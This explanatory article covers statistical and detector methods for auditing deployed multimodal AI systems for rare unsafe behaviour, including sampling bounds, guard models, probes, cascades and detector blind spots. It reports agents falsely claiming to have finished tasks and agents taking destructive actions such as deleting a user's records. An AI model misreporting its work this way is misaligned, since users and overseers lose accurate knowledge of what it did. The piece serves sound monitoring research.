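# Auditing deployed multimodal AI systems for rare unsafe behaviour without labelled data

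## What makes rare unsafe behaviour hard to audit?

Auditors of a deployed AI system examine what it did in real use to learn whether it behaved unsafely and how often. Developers also test their systems before release, but these tests cover far fewer uses than deployment does, so they can easily miss rare failures. If a system fails once in 10,000 uses, a pre-release test of 1,000 queries has about a 10% chance of finding any failure, while ten million uses after release would produce about 1,000 failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) makes the point for text models that failures can follow a clean test even if the test queries resemble real ones, because deployment involves so many more queries. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues observe in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) that freshly trained models often produce undesirable outputs, and that later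 training and guardrails only make these outputs improbable. The failures that remain are the ones a test is least likely to find. NIST, the US standards agency, calls monitoring after release crucial because AI systems vary and behave in ways that nobody predicted.

A multimodal system takes in or produces images, video, audio or actions as well as text. Its operator usually keeps a deployment log, in which each record contains one request, any attached files, and what the system returned or did. Unsafe behaviour varies with the kind of system. An image generator, asked for a picture of a named politician at a rally, might return a realistic nude of her. A vision-language assistant, which answers questions about pictures, might read "0.5 mg" on a photographed medicine label as "5 mg" and advise ten times the right dose. A computer-use agent, which operates a computer by clicking and typing,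 might respond to a request to free up disk space by deleting the only copy of someone's tax records. None of these users asked for anything harmful. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) covers this kind of accident in computer-use agents.

A failure is one use of the system in which its behaviour was unsafe by the audit's written definition. The definition has to come first, because the count depends on it. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), the researchers drew 9,000 answers from each of several text models and counted failures in three ways: harmful answers only, harmful answers plus failures to refuse, and both of these plus gibberish. Gemma failed to refuse in 14.14% of its answers and produced almost no gibberish; GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.10%. The expected number of failures is the number of queries times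 the failure probability, so a decision to count gibberish adds about 61,000 failures per million queries for GPT-OSS and next to none for Gemma. (These were stress-test prompts. Ordinary traffic would give much lower rates.)

A review is a costly examination of one record, by a person or a strong model, to decide whether it is a failure. The verdict is the record's label. At six minutes a review, ten million records would take a million hours, or about 500 people working for a year, so every audit has a review budget, which is the number of records the auditor can afford to review. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same scarcity in a stream of decisions issued by an AI system. Its algorithms choose which decisions go to an expert and which go through automatically, consulting the expert as seldom as possible while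 keeping the fraction of unaudited errors below a chosen limit. The expert can still correct those decisions, whereas an auditor of a log reviews them afterwards, usually with a fixed budget.

Prevalence is the share of all records that are failures, but some audits give some records more weight than others. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) measures harmful content on the image-sharing platform Pinterest by counting views rather than items. A violating picture with a million views therefore counts a million times as much as one with a single view. This suits a platform where many people see the same picture. For a system that generates a new output for each request, counting every record once is simpler.

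### Ten million records, ten thousand reviews

Suppose a hypothetical log holds 10,000,000 records, of which 1,000 are failures, a prevalence of 1 in 10,000. The auditor does not know the prevalence and has a budget of 10,000 reviews, one thousandth of the log. The scale is realistic enough, since *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports misbehaviour in the real traffic of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as incidents per 100,000 assistant turns, and the hypothetical log has 10 failures per 100,000 records.

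The obvious plan is to draw 10,000 records at random and review them all. The expected number of failures among them is 10,000 × 1/10,000, which is one. The chance of finding none is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37.

More than a third of such audits would find no failures after a thousand hours of work. Another 37% would find exactly one, and the remaining 26% would find two or more, in which case the auditor's natural estimate of the failure rate would be at least double the true rate.

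Rare failures take far more reviews to catch than common ones. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes checking whether staff at AI companies understand the research their AI systems produce. It calculates that with a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits give a 99% chance of catching at least one failure. With a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the same chance requires about 46,000 random reviews.

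An empty list is still evidence, and there is a standard way to say how much. Let p be the true failure rate and n the number of random reviews. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, and therefore n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

If n random reviews find no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 with the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons who were reporting no complications from new keyhole operations. For smaller n, solving the equation exactly is safer. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* ran each original task five times and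 kept only the tasks with no unsafe runs, to make sure that its method caused the harms it elicited. For any single task, five clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45% at the same 95% level.

In the ten-million-record log, 10,000 reviews with no failures give an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the failure rate. That bound allows for 3,000 failures, three times the actual number. To lower it to the true rate of 1 in 10,000, the auditor would need 30,000 reviews without a failure, which has only a 5% chance of happening at that rate.

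The 3/n rule gives an upper bound on the failure rate, not an estimate of it, and people do confuse the two. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, notes that when regulators have companies use 3/n to assign a frequency to side effects that never appeared in trials, some of them look more common than they are. The rule also requires a random sample. Ten thousand clean records drawn only from users who complained, or from a single day, do not bound the failure rate in the whole log. If the sample is random, the bound holds even when the failures are concentrated in one week or one user's account, because the randomness in the calculation comes from the auditor's selection.

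### What a detector changes

A proxy detector, or detector for short, automatically scores every record using little compute. The score correlates with failure but does not establish it. The auditor sets a threshold, and the detector flags records that score above it. Suppose that it flags 20,000 of the ten million records, including 800 of the 1,000 failures.

| | Failures | Harmless | All records |
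|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 19,200 | 20,000 |
| Unflagged | 200 | 9,979,800 | 9,980,000 |
| Whole log | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 |

Recall is the share of failures that the detector catches (800 of 1,000, or 80%). Precision is the share of flagged records that are failures (800 of 20,000, or 4%). The false positive rate is the share of harmless records that the detector flags (19,200 of 9,999,000, or about 0.19%).

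By most standards this is a good detector. It catches four failures in five and leaves 99.8% of harmless records alone, and still 24 of every 25 flags are false alarms. The reason is visible in the formula for precision, with p for prevalence, r for recall and f for the false positive rate:

precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f).

When p is tiny, harmless records outnumber failures so heavily that even a very small f produces far more false positives than true positives. Improving recall barely raises precision. A detector that caught all 1,000 failures at the same false positive rate would have a precision of 5%. Halving the false positive rate instead would nearly double precision, to 7.7%.

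Doctors know the effect from screening for rare diseases. Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000), in *The First Positive*, describe a newborn, the child of one of the authors, who tested positive for a disorder that affects about 1 baby in 250,000. The test had given no positive result in the 13,000 babies before. If its false positive rate was truly zero, the child certainly had the disorder. If the rate was 1 in 13,000, the probability fell to 4.9%, and at 3 in 13,000, the rule-of-three bound, to 1.7%. Thirteen thousand clean results could not settle which of these was right. (The child turned out to be healthy.)

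For an auditor who can review 10,000 records, a failure rate of 4% among flagged records is still a great improvement on 0.01% in the whole log. Reviewing a random half of the flagged records would find about 400 failures, while reviewing 10,000 records picked at random from the whole log would find about one. But the detector misses 200 failures among the 9,980,000 unflagged records (bottom left of the table), or about 1 in 50,000. If these failures have something in common, such as a kind of image that the detector scores low, an auditor who reviews only flagged records will never learn that this kind of failure, called a blind spot, exists.

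### Finding failures, estimating their rate, noticing change

"How safe is this system?" can mean three different things, and a review plan that works well for one may be useless for another.

An engineer who wants to fix the system needs examples of its failures. The sensible way to find them is to review the cases the detector flags. These examples can be unrepresentative as long as they are varied.

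A regulator, or a company deciding whether to keep a product on sale, needs to know the failure rate, which can't be calculated from the 400 failures found in 10,000 flagged records. Dividing the two gives 4%, which is 400 times too high. Scaling up to all the flagged records gives 800 failures, which is too low because it leaves out the failures the detector missed. Estimating the rate requires every record to have a known, nonzero chance of review. The Pinterest system meets this condition while still using a detector. Its risk score makes suspicious items more likely to enter the daily sample but is never used as a label, and the calculation afterwards corrects for the unequal chances. Dobi and colleagues also keep this measurement separate from enforcement, so its labels never lead to action against a user.

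Without that sort of help, estimating the failure rate takes many reviews. For a rare failure with rate p and n random reviews, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(p/n). With 10,000 reviews of the example log, the margin is about 2 in 10,000, twice the true rate. Reducing it to a fifth of the true rate would take about 960,000 reviews.

In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) calculated in advance how many transcripts they would need to review to answer different questions. The transcripts recorded AI agents doing benchmark tasks, mostly coding and research, and the failures they sought were flaws in the benchmarks. Ruling out a flaw rate of 5% took about 59 clean transcripts if the reviewer missed nothing, and about 119 if the reviewer missed half the flaws. Estimating a rate below 10% to within five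 percentage points took about 200. Measuring the recall of an automatic scanner took about 100 confirmed flaws, which meant reading around 1,000 transcripts at a prevalence of 10%. The same calculations apply to deployment logs, but rarer failures require far more records. A margin of five percentage points is too wide to be useful when the rate is 0.01%, and reviewers sampling the example log at random would have to read about a million records to find 100 failures.

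To tell whether failures have increased after a model update, an operator must repeat the same measurement in the same way, though its absolute level can be slightly off. Small samples are too unreliable for this. If failures in the example log doubled to 2,000, a fresh random review of 10,000 records would be expected to find two failures instead of one, and would still find none 14% of the time. The number of flags can be tracked without further review, but with the detector unchanged, the same doubling would raise it only from 20,000 to 20,800, and a slight shift in harmless traffic could do the same. Pinterest compares weekly averages and can typically detect changes of 5% to 6.5% of a policy's average level, but it uses between 10,000 and 100,000 labels a day for each policy, which is practical only because a multimodal language model does the labelling.

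The operator must also decide whether the rate or the number of failures matters more, since the two can move in opposite directions. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates, from OpenAI's published figures and some simplifying assumptions, that the rate of undesired ChatGPT responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm fell to a little over half its earlier level while the number of such conversations roughly tripled. By this estimate, total harm grew even though each conversation became safer. The paper also repeats OpenAI's warning that when the events being measured are rare, small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers considerably.

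### What "without labelled data" means

An audit without labelled data starts with no verdicts on the deployed system's records, and the auditor can afford to obtain only a few. The auditor's tools may still rely on labels from other data. For example, a nudity classifier used as a detector probably learned from millions of labelled photographs, and it may come with a published recall figure. But that figure applies to those photographs, and nobody has checked whether it holds for the pictures that the audited generator makes for its users.

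Some rare events can be identified without labels. Dorman and colleagues tested their methods on a small text model that writes children's stories, and the rare event was a story that is very hard to read, which a standard readability formula scores exactly. They could also steer the model towards such stories and correct for the steering afterwards. But no formula can be used to determine whether a picture degrades a real person or whether a deleted folder mattered to its owner, and an auditor working from a log of past use cannot generate more of the rare cases.

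Without labels, recall is much harder to estimate than precision. Of the figures in the table above, the auditor starts with only those in the right-hand column, which show 20,000 flagged records and 9,980,000 unflagged. Reviewing 500 randomly chosen flagged records should turn up about 20 failures, which would put precision somewhere near 4%. Recall also depends on the 200 failures in the unflagged records, and if the auditor used the entire budget of 10,000 random reviews there, the expected number found would be 0.2.

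## What can serve as a cheap detector when nothing is labelled?

A detector must score all ten million records in the example log, so its cost depends mainly on the time per record. At one millisecond each, the job takes under three hours on one machine. A call to a large judge model takes about four seconds, so scoring every record that way would take 463 days of computing. An operator can shorten the wait by running many calls at once but still pays for all of them.

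There must also be a reason to expect the detector's score to correlate with failure. The reason may come from labels on other data, labels from the audited system, access to a model's weights, or just an assumption, such as that strange records are riskier than ordinary ones. An auditor who starts without labels can use some detectors immediately, but can use those that need labels from the audited system only after a round of review.

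### Recall at the review budget

An auditor who can review 10,000 records can rank the log by detector score and review the top 10,000, or 0.1% of the log. The most relevant measure is then recall within that 0.1%, meaning the share of all failures that it contains. Papers on detectors more often report AUROC, the chance that a random failure scores higher than a random harmless record. AUROC is 0.5 for a useless detector and 1 for a perfect one.

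Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, prove how the two are related. Let R(m) be the recall when the auditor reviews the top fraction m of the records, and let p be the prevalence. Then

average of R(m) over all m from 0 to 1 = p/2 + (1 − p) × AUROC.

When failures are rare, a detector's AUROC almost equals its recall averaged over all review budgets, where a budget is the share of records reviewed, starting from the top of the detector's ranking. If a failure ranks a tenth of the way down, reviewers find it with any budget above 10%, which is 90% of possible budgets. It also ranks above 90% of records. These two percentages match for every failure. Averaging the first over all failures gives average recall, and averaging the second gives AUROC, with a small correction because AUROC compares failures only with non-failures. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, the correction is negligible.

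AUROC gives as much weight to review budgets around 80% of the log as to budgets around 5%, and an auditor who can review only 0.1% will use neither. In the example log, detector A might put 500 of the 1,000 failures in the top 10,000 records and scatter the other 500 evenly through the whole log, while detector B might spread all 1,000 evenly over the top half. Both have an AUROC of 0.75, but reviewing the top 10,000 records finds about 500 failures with A and two with B.

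When failures are common, a fixed review budget limits the recall any detector can reach. If 45% of the records are failures, reviewing 10% of the records catches at most 22% of the failures. Recall figures from samples with different failure rates are therefore not directly comparable.

### Guard models

The most obvious detector is a guard model, which its developers have trained on labelled examples to classify inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. An auditor can run one on a log straight away if the model's categories of harm resemble the audit's definition of failure.

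Llama Guard 4, from Meta, has 12 billion parameters and handles text and images. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares it with a guard model of the paper's own, also called GuardReasoner-Omni, which takes video and audio as well. That model was trained on 181,000 labelled samples, mostly from existing safety datasets, and writes a short piece of reasoning before each verdict. Its output averages 177 tokens, or about 1.8 billion tokens for the example log. The paper reports F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, as a percentage. On harmful prompts, Llama Guard 4 scored 63 for text, 39 for images and 53 for video, where it received 16 still frames per clip. The larger version of GuardReasoner-Omni scored 82 for text, 92 for images, 81 for video and 86 for audio. The results on harmful responses matter more for an audit, because an audit examines what the system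 did. GuardReasoner-Omni averaged 73 on responses, against 86 on prompts, using a smaller set of benchmarks that included no video.

Some assistants also log the reasoning they write before answering. *GuardTrace-VL* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a guard with 3 billion parameters that takes the image, question, reasoning and answer together. In one of its examples, a model's reasoning explains how to bypass the lock on an electrical distribution box, while its final answer recommends calling a professional. On 2,000 test records, the guard averaged an F1 of 93, against 80 for Llama Guard 4 and 89 for GPT-5 with a suitable prompt. More than half of those records were at least potentially harmful. Since F1 depends on precision, and precision depends on how common failures are, the guard's score is weak evidence of how it would do on a log with one failure in 10,000.

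For computer-use agents, the choice of guard matters even more. In *HazardAuditor*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested guards on AgentHazard, a benchmark of runs in which individually plausible steps can add up to harm. Llama Guard 3, an older text guard, caught between 0.5% and 7% of the unsafe runs, depending on the model behind the agent. Their own guard, trained on recorded tool calls and the results of those calls, caught between 85% and 94%. Content guards look for harmful text, so they can miss harmful actions whose commands contain none, such as deleting a folder.

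Even the better guard would flag too many harmless records for an auditor to review everything it flags. On a test with equal numbers of safe and unsafe runs, it misclassified between 4.5% and 13.5% of them, depending on the agent. If it wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless records in the example log, it would produce half a million false alarms, fifty times the review budget. The auditor therefore needs to rank the records by how likely they are to be unsafe. Guards that generate their verdict as a word can provide this ranking if the auditor has access to the probability of "unsafe". Gulati and Wunder use a continuous score of this kind as their baseline, because a yes or no leaves too many records tied.

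### Activations and surrogate models

A model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output, can contain information about errors that the output does not. Gulati and Wunder had three open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, solve text-only maths problems from two datasets and then judge their own answers. One score was the probability of "yes" relative to "no" in that judgement. For the other, they recorded the activations of the model's attention heads just before the judgement, kept the 32 heads that best separated right from wrong answers in the training data, and trained a small neural network, called a probe, on those heads' activations.

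With 5% of answers reviewed, the probe caught more errors than the yes/no score in all six combinations of model and dataset. The gain ranged from 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points, with a median of 7.4. For the model Qwen2.5 on the easier dataset, GSM8K, the probe had a slightly lower AUROC than the yes/no score (0.858 against 0.873, a difference within the margin of error) but caught 40% of the errors against 31%. An auditor choosing by AUROC would therefore have picked the worse detector for reviewing 5% of answers. The gains were smallest on the harder dataset, MATH, partly because errors were common there. Llama 3.1 got nearly half of its answers wrong, so 5% of them could contain at most about 10% of the errors, and the probe caught almost exactly that many.

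Probes need the model's weights and labelled examples of the same kind of task, so an auditor without labels cannot start with them. When a probe trained on one dataset was applied to the other, its AUROC fell in every case, by 0.04 to 0.27, and the yes/no score did better in five cases out of six. The numerical precision and the length limit also changed between datasets, so the drop is not due to the maths alone.

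Many operators build agents on a commercial model whose weights and token probabilities they cannot see. In *Proxy Confidence*, Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026) run a second, open model alongside such an agent and use this surrogate's probabilities as the detector. If a customer asks for a refund on order 4471 and the agent refunds order 4417, the surrogate, given the same conversation and the agent's action, should assign a low probability to "4417". One variant subtracts the log-probability the value would have without the customer's request, so that values do not score well merely for being common. In another, the surrogate answers whether the whole action is correct, and the probability of "yes" is the score. All of these methods require the surrogate to generate at most one word. With a 14-billion-parameter surrogate, scoring takes 123 to 159 milliseconds per action on one graphics processor.

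On 139 hard coding problems, this kind of score had an AUROC of 0.825 with a large surrogate model, compared with 0.598 for the agent's own stated confidence. But across five other datasets, a smaller surrogate beat the agent's stated confidence by only 0.022 on average (95% interval 0.002 to 0.043). The results with a fixed review budget are more encouraging. Zhao and colleagues planted one error in each run and allowed one review per run. Reviewing the action with the lowest score fixed the error 92% of the time on one dataset and 65% on another, compared with 42% and 40% for an action picked at random.

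The method still needs some labels. On some tasks the correct action required an unusual value, so the wrong actions got higher probabilities, and only labelled examples can show whether a high score indicates a correct or a wrong action. The method also works only where reading the action is enough to tell whether it was correct. All these experiments used text-only agents and measured correctness, not safety. An unsafe action, such as deleting the tax records to free up disk space, could score as very likely.

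### Disagreement, distance and complaints

An auditor can look for errors by giving the same record to two models that make different mistakes and scoring it by how far their outputs differ. Zhao and colleagues found that disagreement between two surrogates from different developers predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.80. Sampling one model repeatedly is less informative if its output hardly varies. Two commercial models they tested repeated the same call 94% to 96% of the time, and agreement among their samples predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.62.

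Xiang and colleagues used disagreement between models to limit how many examples experts had to review. Three vision-language models labelled each training example as safe, potentially harmful or harmful, and experts settled the 287 of 9,862 examples to which the models gave three different labels. Disagreement cannot reveal a mistake that all the models share.

A detector can also compare the modalities within a record. For the assistant that misread a medicine label, a text-recognition program could extract "0.5 mg" from the photograph, and the mismatch with "5 mg" in the answer would raise the score. This check is a kind of "model assertion", which Kang, Raghavan, Bailis and Zaharia proposed in 2020 as a function over a model's inputs and outputs that signals a likely error. One of their examples triggers when the class a model assigns to an object in a video changes rapidly.

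Distance in an embedding space needs no labels. An embedding model turns each record into a list of numbers, placing similar records close together. Each record's score is its distance from its nearest neighbours. This takes one pass of a small model per record, plus a search for neighbours. A high score marks an unusual record, which may just involve a rare language or an odd hobby. The misread medicine label would probably score low, because it looks like thousands of harmless questions about medicine labels. Distance is more useful for finding kinds of failure that nobody thought to define than for finding known ones.

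User reports and telemetry (technical data that a product records about its own use) take almost no extra work to gather, since the operator usually has them already. Complaints, repeated requests, undone actions and abandoned sessions can all raise a record's score. But a harm is reported only if someone notices it and has a way to complain. A man who asks an image generator for a photograph of a politician at a rally and receives a nude image of the politician may simply delete it, and the politician never learns that it existed. Telemetry can work better where it allows a direct check. If an agent tells a customer that her refund has gone through but the payment system shows no refund, the mismatch is close to proof of a failure.

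| Detector | Score | Cost on ten million records | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model | Verdict, or the probability of "unsafe" | About 1.8 billion output tokens for GuardReasoner-Omni | Labels from other data, and categories that match the audit |
| Activation probe | Output of a small classifier on activations | One extra pass per record, unless the operator saved the activations | Model weights and labels from the same task |
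| Surrogate confidence | Probability of the action under a second model | 14 to 18 days on one graphics processor | The full context, and a few labels to fix the direction |
| Disagreement | Difference between two outputs | One run of each extra model per record | Models or modalities that fail differently |
| Embedding distance | Distance to the nearest records | One pass of a small model, plus a search | Failures that look unusual |
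| Reports and telemetry | Complaints, undone actions, mismatched logs | Almost nothing | A user or a system log that registers the harm |

### Word counts against judge models

A more expensive detector is not always better. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies false successes, in which an agent claims to have finished a task it did not finish. For example, an airline agent might tell a customer that her $686 refund is on its way when the database has no record of it. These failures generate few complaints at first because customers believe the problem is solved.

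The main data were 9,876 text transcripts from tau2-bench, a simulation of airline, retail and telecom customer service, with agents from eight model families. The simulation grades every run automatically by checking whether the database ended up in the right state. Advani labelled 616 of the 1,730 failed runs as false successes, using text patterns that pick out claims of completion and exclude admissions of failure. Human labels agreed with the patterns on 91.5% of a sample of 200 labelled runs.

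The detector was a classifier that combines many small decision trees and uses only weighted counts of words and word pairs. It was trained on examples labelled as false or true successes. It was compared with five judge models, each run with five prompts, and three of them were also run with a prompt containing the full task specification. No judge exceeded an AUROC of 0.65. The table compares the classifier with the strongest judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it was not shown the agent's closing message, and gives 95% intervals in brackets.

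| Share of runs flagged | Classifier recall | Classifier precision | Judge recall | Judge precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% (43–59) | 72% (57–86) | 6% (3–10) | 56% (22–89) |
| 10% | 72% (63–80) | 50% (40–60) | 13% (8–17) | 58% (32–79) |
| 20% | 89% (82–95) | 31% (24–38) | 25% (18–31) | 55% (39–71) |

The classifier took 1.19 milliseconds per transcript on an ordinary processor, and the judge took about 4,000, so the classifier was more than 3,300 times as fast.

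The comparison is not quite fair to the judge, because the published figures imply that false successes made up about 45% of its sample but only about 7% of the classifier's. Flagging 10% of the judge's sample could therefore catch at most 22% of its false successes. If the judge's results are rescaled to a prevalence of 7%, interpolating between the published points, it would catch about 16% of false successes at a 10% flag rate, with a precision of about 11%. The classifier still catches more than four times that share, and the judge no longer appears more precise.

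The classifier's figures may also overstate its performance. Joining its three recall points with straight lines gives an average recall of about 88%, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.91 by Gulati and Wunder's formula. Advani reports an AUROC of 0.94 for a random split, in which training and test runs can share tasks, and 0.83 when the test tasks are new. Since 0.91 is closer to 0.94, the recall figures seem to come from the random split, so an auditor should expect lower recall on unfamiliar tasks.

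The drop is larger on a new domain. A classifier trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, had an AUROC of about 0.67. Logistic regression, a simpler model, reached 0.79 to 0.83 with 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain. In the example log, where 4% of flagged records are failures, finding 100 failures would take about 2,500 reviews, a quarter of the budget, and all 100 would be failures that the existing detector already catches.

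Results on a second benchmark, AppWorld, suggest that the approach does not depend on the agent's wording. The agents wrote code to use personal apps, the labels came from a database field, and the classifier saw only the sequence of calls to the apps. It separated false successes from admitted failures with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.54 for the best judge. In a typical false success, the agent read data repeatedly, changed nothing and then reported success. An auditor could count a computer-use agent's clicks and keystrokes in the same way, though neither benchmark includes agents that work from screenshots.

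Used alone, such a classifier would still give an auditor far more false alarms than real failures. At the 5% setting, it wrongly flagged about 1.5% of true successes. At the same rates, it would catch 510 failures in the example log but also raise 150,000 false alarms.

### Cascades

The usual way to handle that many false alarms is a cascade, in which a score that takes little compute determines which records go to a more compute-intensive detector. *Filter-And-Refine* (2025) describes one for a video platform that receives hundreds of millions of new videos a day. A light model, the router, discards low-risk videos, and a large multimodal model processes only the rest. The design comes from recommendation systems, which also use a low-compute step to narrow a huge catalogue before ranking what remains.

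Suppose a judge model examines the 20,000 flagged records in the example log, of which 800 are failures, and keeps 90% of the failures and 5% of the harmless records. That leaves 720 failures and 960 false alarms, which raises precision from 4% to 43%. People can then review all 1,680 remaining records with less than a fifth of the budget. At four seconds a record, the judge needs 22 hours of computing, compared with 463 days for the whole log.

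The price is recall, because a failure must pass every stage:

recall of the cascade = r₁ × r₂ = 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72,

where r₁ is the recall of the first stage and r₂ is the share of the failures reaching the second stage that it keeps. If the human reviewers then recognise 90% of the failures they see, overall recall falls to 65%. Three stages that each look respectable together lose more than a third of the failures.

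The judge's published recall cannot be used as r₂, because the first stage changes which failures reach the judge. Suppose each stage alone would catch 80% of all failures. The cascade catches 64% if their misses are independent, 80% if they miss exactly the same failures, and only 60% if their misses never overlap. Two detectors that miss different failures therefore make a poor cascade, but they would work well in parallel, with the auditor reviewing whatever either one flags.

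A cascade also assumes that the later stage is better than the earlier one at telling failures from harmless records. In the false-success study, the judge was worse than the word-count classifier, so using it as the second stage would have discarded many of the classifier's correct flags. Advani instead averaged the two scores, with three quarters of the weight on the classifier, which raised the AUROC slightly, from 0.834 to 0.855.

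If the later stage really is better, the first stage's threshold should be loose, because the later stage cannot recover anything the first discards. In *Filter-And-Refine*, the router filters out videos it rates as low-risk before they reach the large model, so the whole system's recall cannot exceed the router's. Doubling the share of runs that the word-count classifier flagged, from 10% to 20%, raised its recall from 72% to 89%, and a good second stage could remove most of the extra false alarms.

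## Which failures do multimodal detectors miss, and why?

The detector in the example log misses 200 of the 1,000 failures. Some of these may score just below its threshold, so a lower threshold would catch them. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) gives an example from MSSBench, a benchmark that pairs safe and dangerous scenes. A user asks for the best camera settings for moving trains. In one photograph the user is looking down on a rail yard, and in the other they are standing on the track. Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model, put the probability of danger at 8.5% for the yard and 26.9% for the track. It labelled both scenes safe because both figures are below 50%, but an auditor ranking records by score would still have reviewed the track photograph first. Across 600 such pairs, the model scored the dangerous scene higher in 88% but labelled both scenes correctly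 in only 40%.

Loosening the detector's threshold does little to catch failures in its blind spots, because the auditor might have to review most of the log to reach them. To catch them another way, the auditor has to know why the detector misses them.

### Harm in the combination

*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking how to serve a dish shown in a photograph. The request is harmless if the food is fresh and dangerous if it has spoiled, but asking for a description of the spoiled dish is harmless.

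| | "Describe this dish" | "How should I serve this dish?" |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh food | Harmless | Harmless |
| Spoiled food | Harmless | Unsafe, if the assistant gives serving tips |

A detector that receives only the photograph cannot tell the two spoiled-food records apart. If 1,000 users send pictures of spoiled food and ten of them ask how to serve it, the detector must flag all 1,000 or none. A detector that receives only the request also cannot tell the two serving questions apart.

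Either detector can still achieve a high AUROC. If the image-only detector, which has no access to the request, gives spoiled food the higher score, the unsafe record ranks above two of the three harmless ones and ties with the third. Counting a tie as half gives an AUROC of (1 + 1 + ½)/3, or about 0.83.

An unsafe combination can also occur within a single generated image. A syringe and white powder are each acceptable to draw, but together they suggest drug use. In *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected 51 such pairs and had three experts check the resulting images. They then ran common moderation methods on pictures from the image generator FLUX.1. The false positive rates below are calculated from their published recall, precision and accuracy.

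| Method | What it reads | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T | Prompt | 83% | 35% |
| Q16 | Image | 53% | 1.2% |
| LLaVA-Guard | Image | 47% | 1.0% |
| PerspectiveVision | Image | 25% | 1.2% |
| MultiHeaded | Image | 21% | 0.6% |
| nsfw-I | Image | 0.6% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion filter | Image | 0% | About 0% |
| NSFW-T and Q16 together | Prompt and image | 92% | 35% |

The last two single methods in the list detect explicit content such as nudity, which these pictures don't contain. NSFW-T has the highest recall of any single method, but at its false positive rate it would raise 3.5 million false alarms in the example log. Its published precision of 96% doesn't reflect this, because the test set had about twelve unsafe images for every safe one.

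Zhang, Liang and colleagues also embedded the pictures with CLIP, a model that places texts and images in one shared space. Pictures of unsafe combinations lay near or between pictures of the individual safe concepts and did not form their own cluster. A detector based on embedding distance would therefore probably give them low scores too.

### Detectors that read the wrong thing

A detector that receives both the image and the request may still rely on a superficial property. A benchmark score will not reveal this if the benchmark's labels happen to follow the same property.

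In MSSBench's chat requests, the safe pictures came from a standard photo collection, and the unsafe ones are larger pictures from the web. Barrios and Barrios found that the rule "unsafe if the longest side exceeds 640 pixels" labelled 82.3% of the 1,200 cases correctly. The rule beat four of seven commercial models and statistically tied with two. Only Claude Opus 5.5 did better, at 88.4%. The rule's accuracy fell to 50% on 88 pairs with matched image sizes, and in a deployment log it would mostly flag people whose cameras take large pictures.

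Models do not necessarily use a shortcut that is available to them. When Barrios and Barrios padded every picture to the same size, AUROC fell by only 0.013 and 0.006 for the two open models that ranked these scenes best.

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues checked five public benchmarks for shortcuts and found one in each. On three of them, a simple classifier given only colour statistics separated safe from unsafe records with an AUROC of 0.89, 0.99 and 1.00. Colour separated the records poorly on the other two, VSCBench and MSSBench (0.59), but there a probe on a model's image activations reached 0.88 to 0.90 on new photographs. Those activations cannot contain anything about the request, because the models process the image first and the activations at each position depend only on what came before.

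When a harmless and a harmful request share the same photograph, a detector can't tell them apart by the image alone. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues paired requests this way using 198 photographs, but the requests could still be told apart by their wording. A probe on the model Qwen3-VL-8B had an AUROC of 0.94 with the photographs and 0.96 with a plain grey canvas in their place. Dropping every pair that contained any of 80 hazard terms made no real difference.

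Their last control crosses scenes with requests, as in the food table. Each of 600 groups combines a safe and a hazardous scene with a request to act and a request to describe, so one record in four is unsafe. A rule that uses only one modality always gives the unsafe record the same score as a harmless one, so it can rank the unsafe record first in at most half of the groups. Probes on activations from an intermediate layer ranked it first in 95.8% of groups for Qwen3-VL-8B and 93.0% for the smaller SmolVLM2-2.2B. Near the output, these figures fell to 83.1% and 55.6%, so an auditor's results depend on which layer's activations are saved.

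Probes that received separate activations for the image and the text, simply joined into one list, still reached 93.0% and 85.9%. This is less surprising than it sounds, because a weighted sum with a threshold can express "hazardous scene and request to act". A detector for this kind of harm may not need an elaborate account of how image and text interact, but it does need both inputs, and training examples in which both matter. (The requests to describe came from only eight templates, so their wording may have made the task easier.)

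### False positives at a fixed target

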